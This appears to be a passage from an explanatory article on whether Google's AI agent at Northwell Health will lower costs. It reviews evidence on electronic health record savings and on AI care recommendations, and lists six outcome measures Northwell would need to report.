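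AI's medical advice may also raise spending. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that AI models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Google's agent mainly summarizes records, but if a doctor asks it what to do next, it may recommend more tests than a colleague would.

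### What earlier record software did to costs

In 2005, RAND researchers estimated that electronic health records could save the United States about $81 billion a year. Health technology companies had helped pay for the work. Eight years later, two other RAND researchers wrote that the savings had not appeared. They blamed slow adoption, systems that could not exchange data, and a failure to change how care was delivered.

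Agha (2014) found that billed charges for Medicare patients rose by 1.3% after hospitals adopted record software, with no savings even five years later. Dranove and colleagues (2014) found that hospitals' own costs rose at first. After three years, costs had fallen by about 3% in places with many technology workers, which presumably include New York, but not elsewhere. Savings are therefore possible with the right staff and enough time. Neither study examined whether patients paid less, and no study appears to have shown that savings from record software lowered what patients paid.

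Hospital executives still tend to describe the return on such projects as a gain for the hospital. *Health systems project big returns from EHR investments*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Trinity Health in North Dakota expects nearly $1 billion from its Epic project, and it quotes the head of a New Jersey hospital on "improved revenue capture". Trinity expects to save $5 million to $6 million a year by retiring old software, so nearly all of the projected return must come from other sources. Better revenue capture means the hospital collects more money from insurers and patients.

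### What Northwell would need to publish

To show that patients or the people who insure them pay less, Northwell would need to report these results:

1. **CT scans and repeat CT scans per 1,000 emergency visits.** A randomized trial among emergency doctors would supply both.
2. **Total payments for those patients over the next 90 days, divided between the patient and the insurer.** An avoided CT saves little if the doctor orders an MRI instead, or if the patient comes back for the CT a week later.
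3. **The severity of the conditions billed, alongside the treatment given.** If recorded anemia rises faster among the agent's patients than in the comparison group but transfusions do not, the software has probably changed the bill more than the care.
4. **Paid hours, appeals filed and money recovered in the denial department.** Northwell could give the agent to some teams six months before others and compare them during that time.
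5. **The full cost of the product.** This includes Google's fees, training, integration, testing and the time staff spend checking its work.
6. **Negotiated prices before and after the next round of insurer contracts.** The comparison should be with New York hospitals that don't use the agent.

Outsiders can already partly check the last item, because federal rules require hospitals to publish the prices they negotiate with each insurer. The files are messy, but a researcher could track the price of an abdominal CT at Northwell and its competitors over several years.

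Premiums are not on the list because the effect would be too small to detect. Changes in drug prices, wages and the health of the people insured would hide even the $18 from the hopeful case. If Northwell reports that the agent has lowered premiums, it will need far better evidence than a smaller increase than expected.
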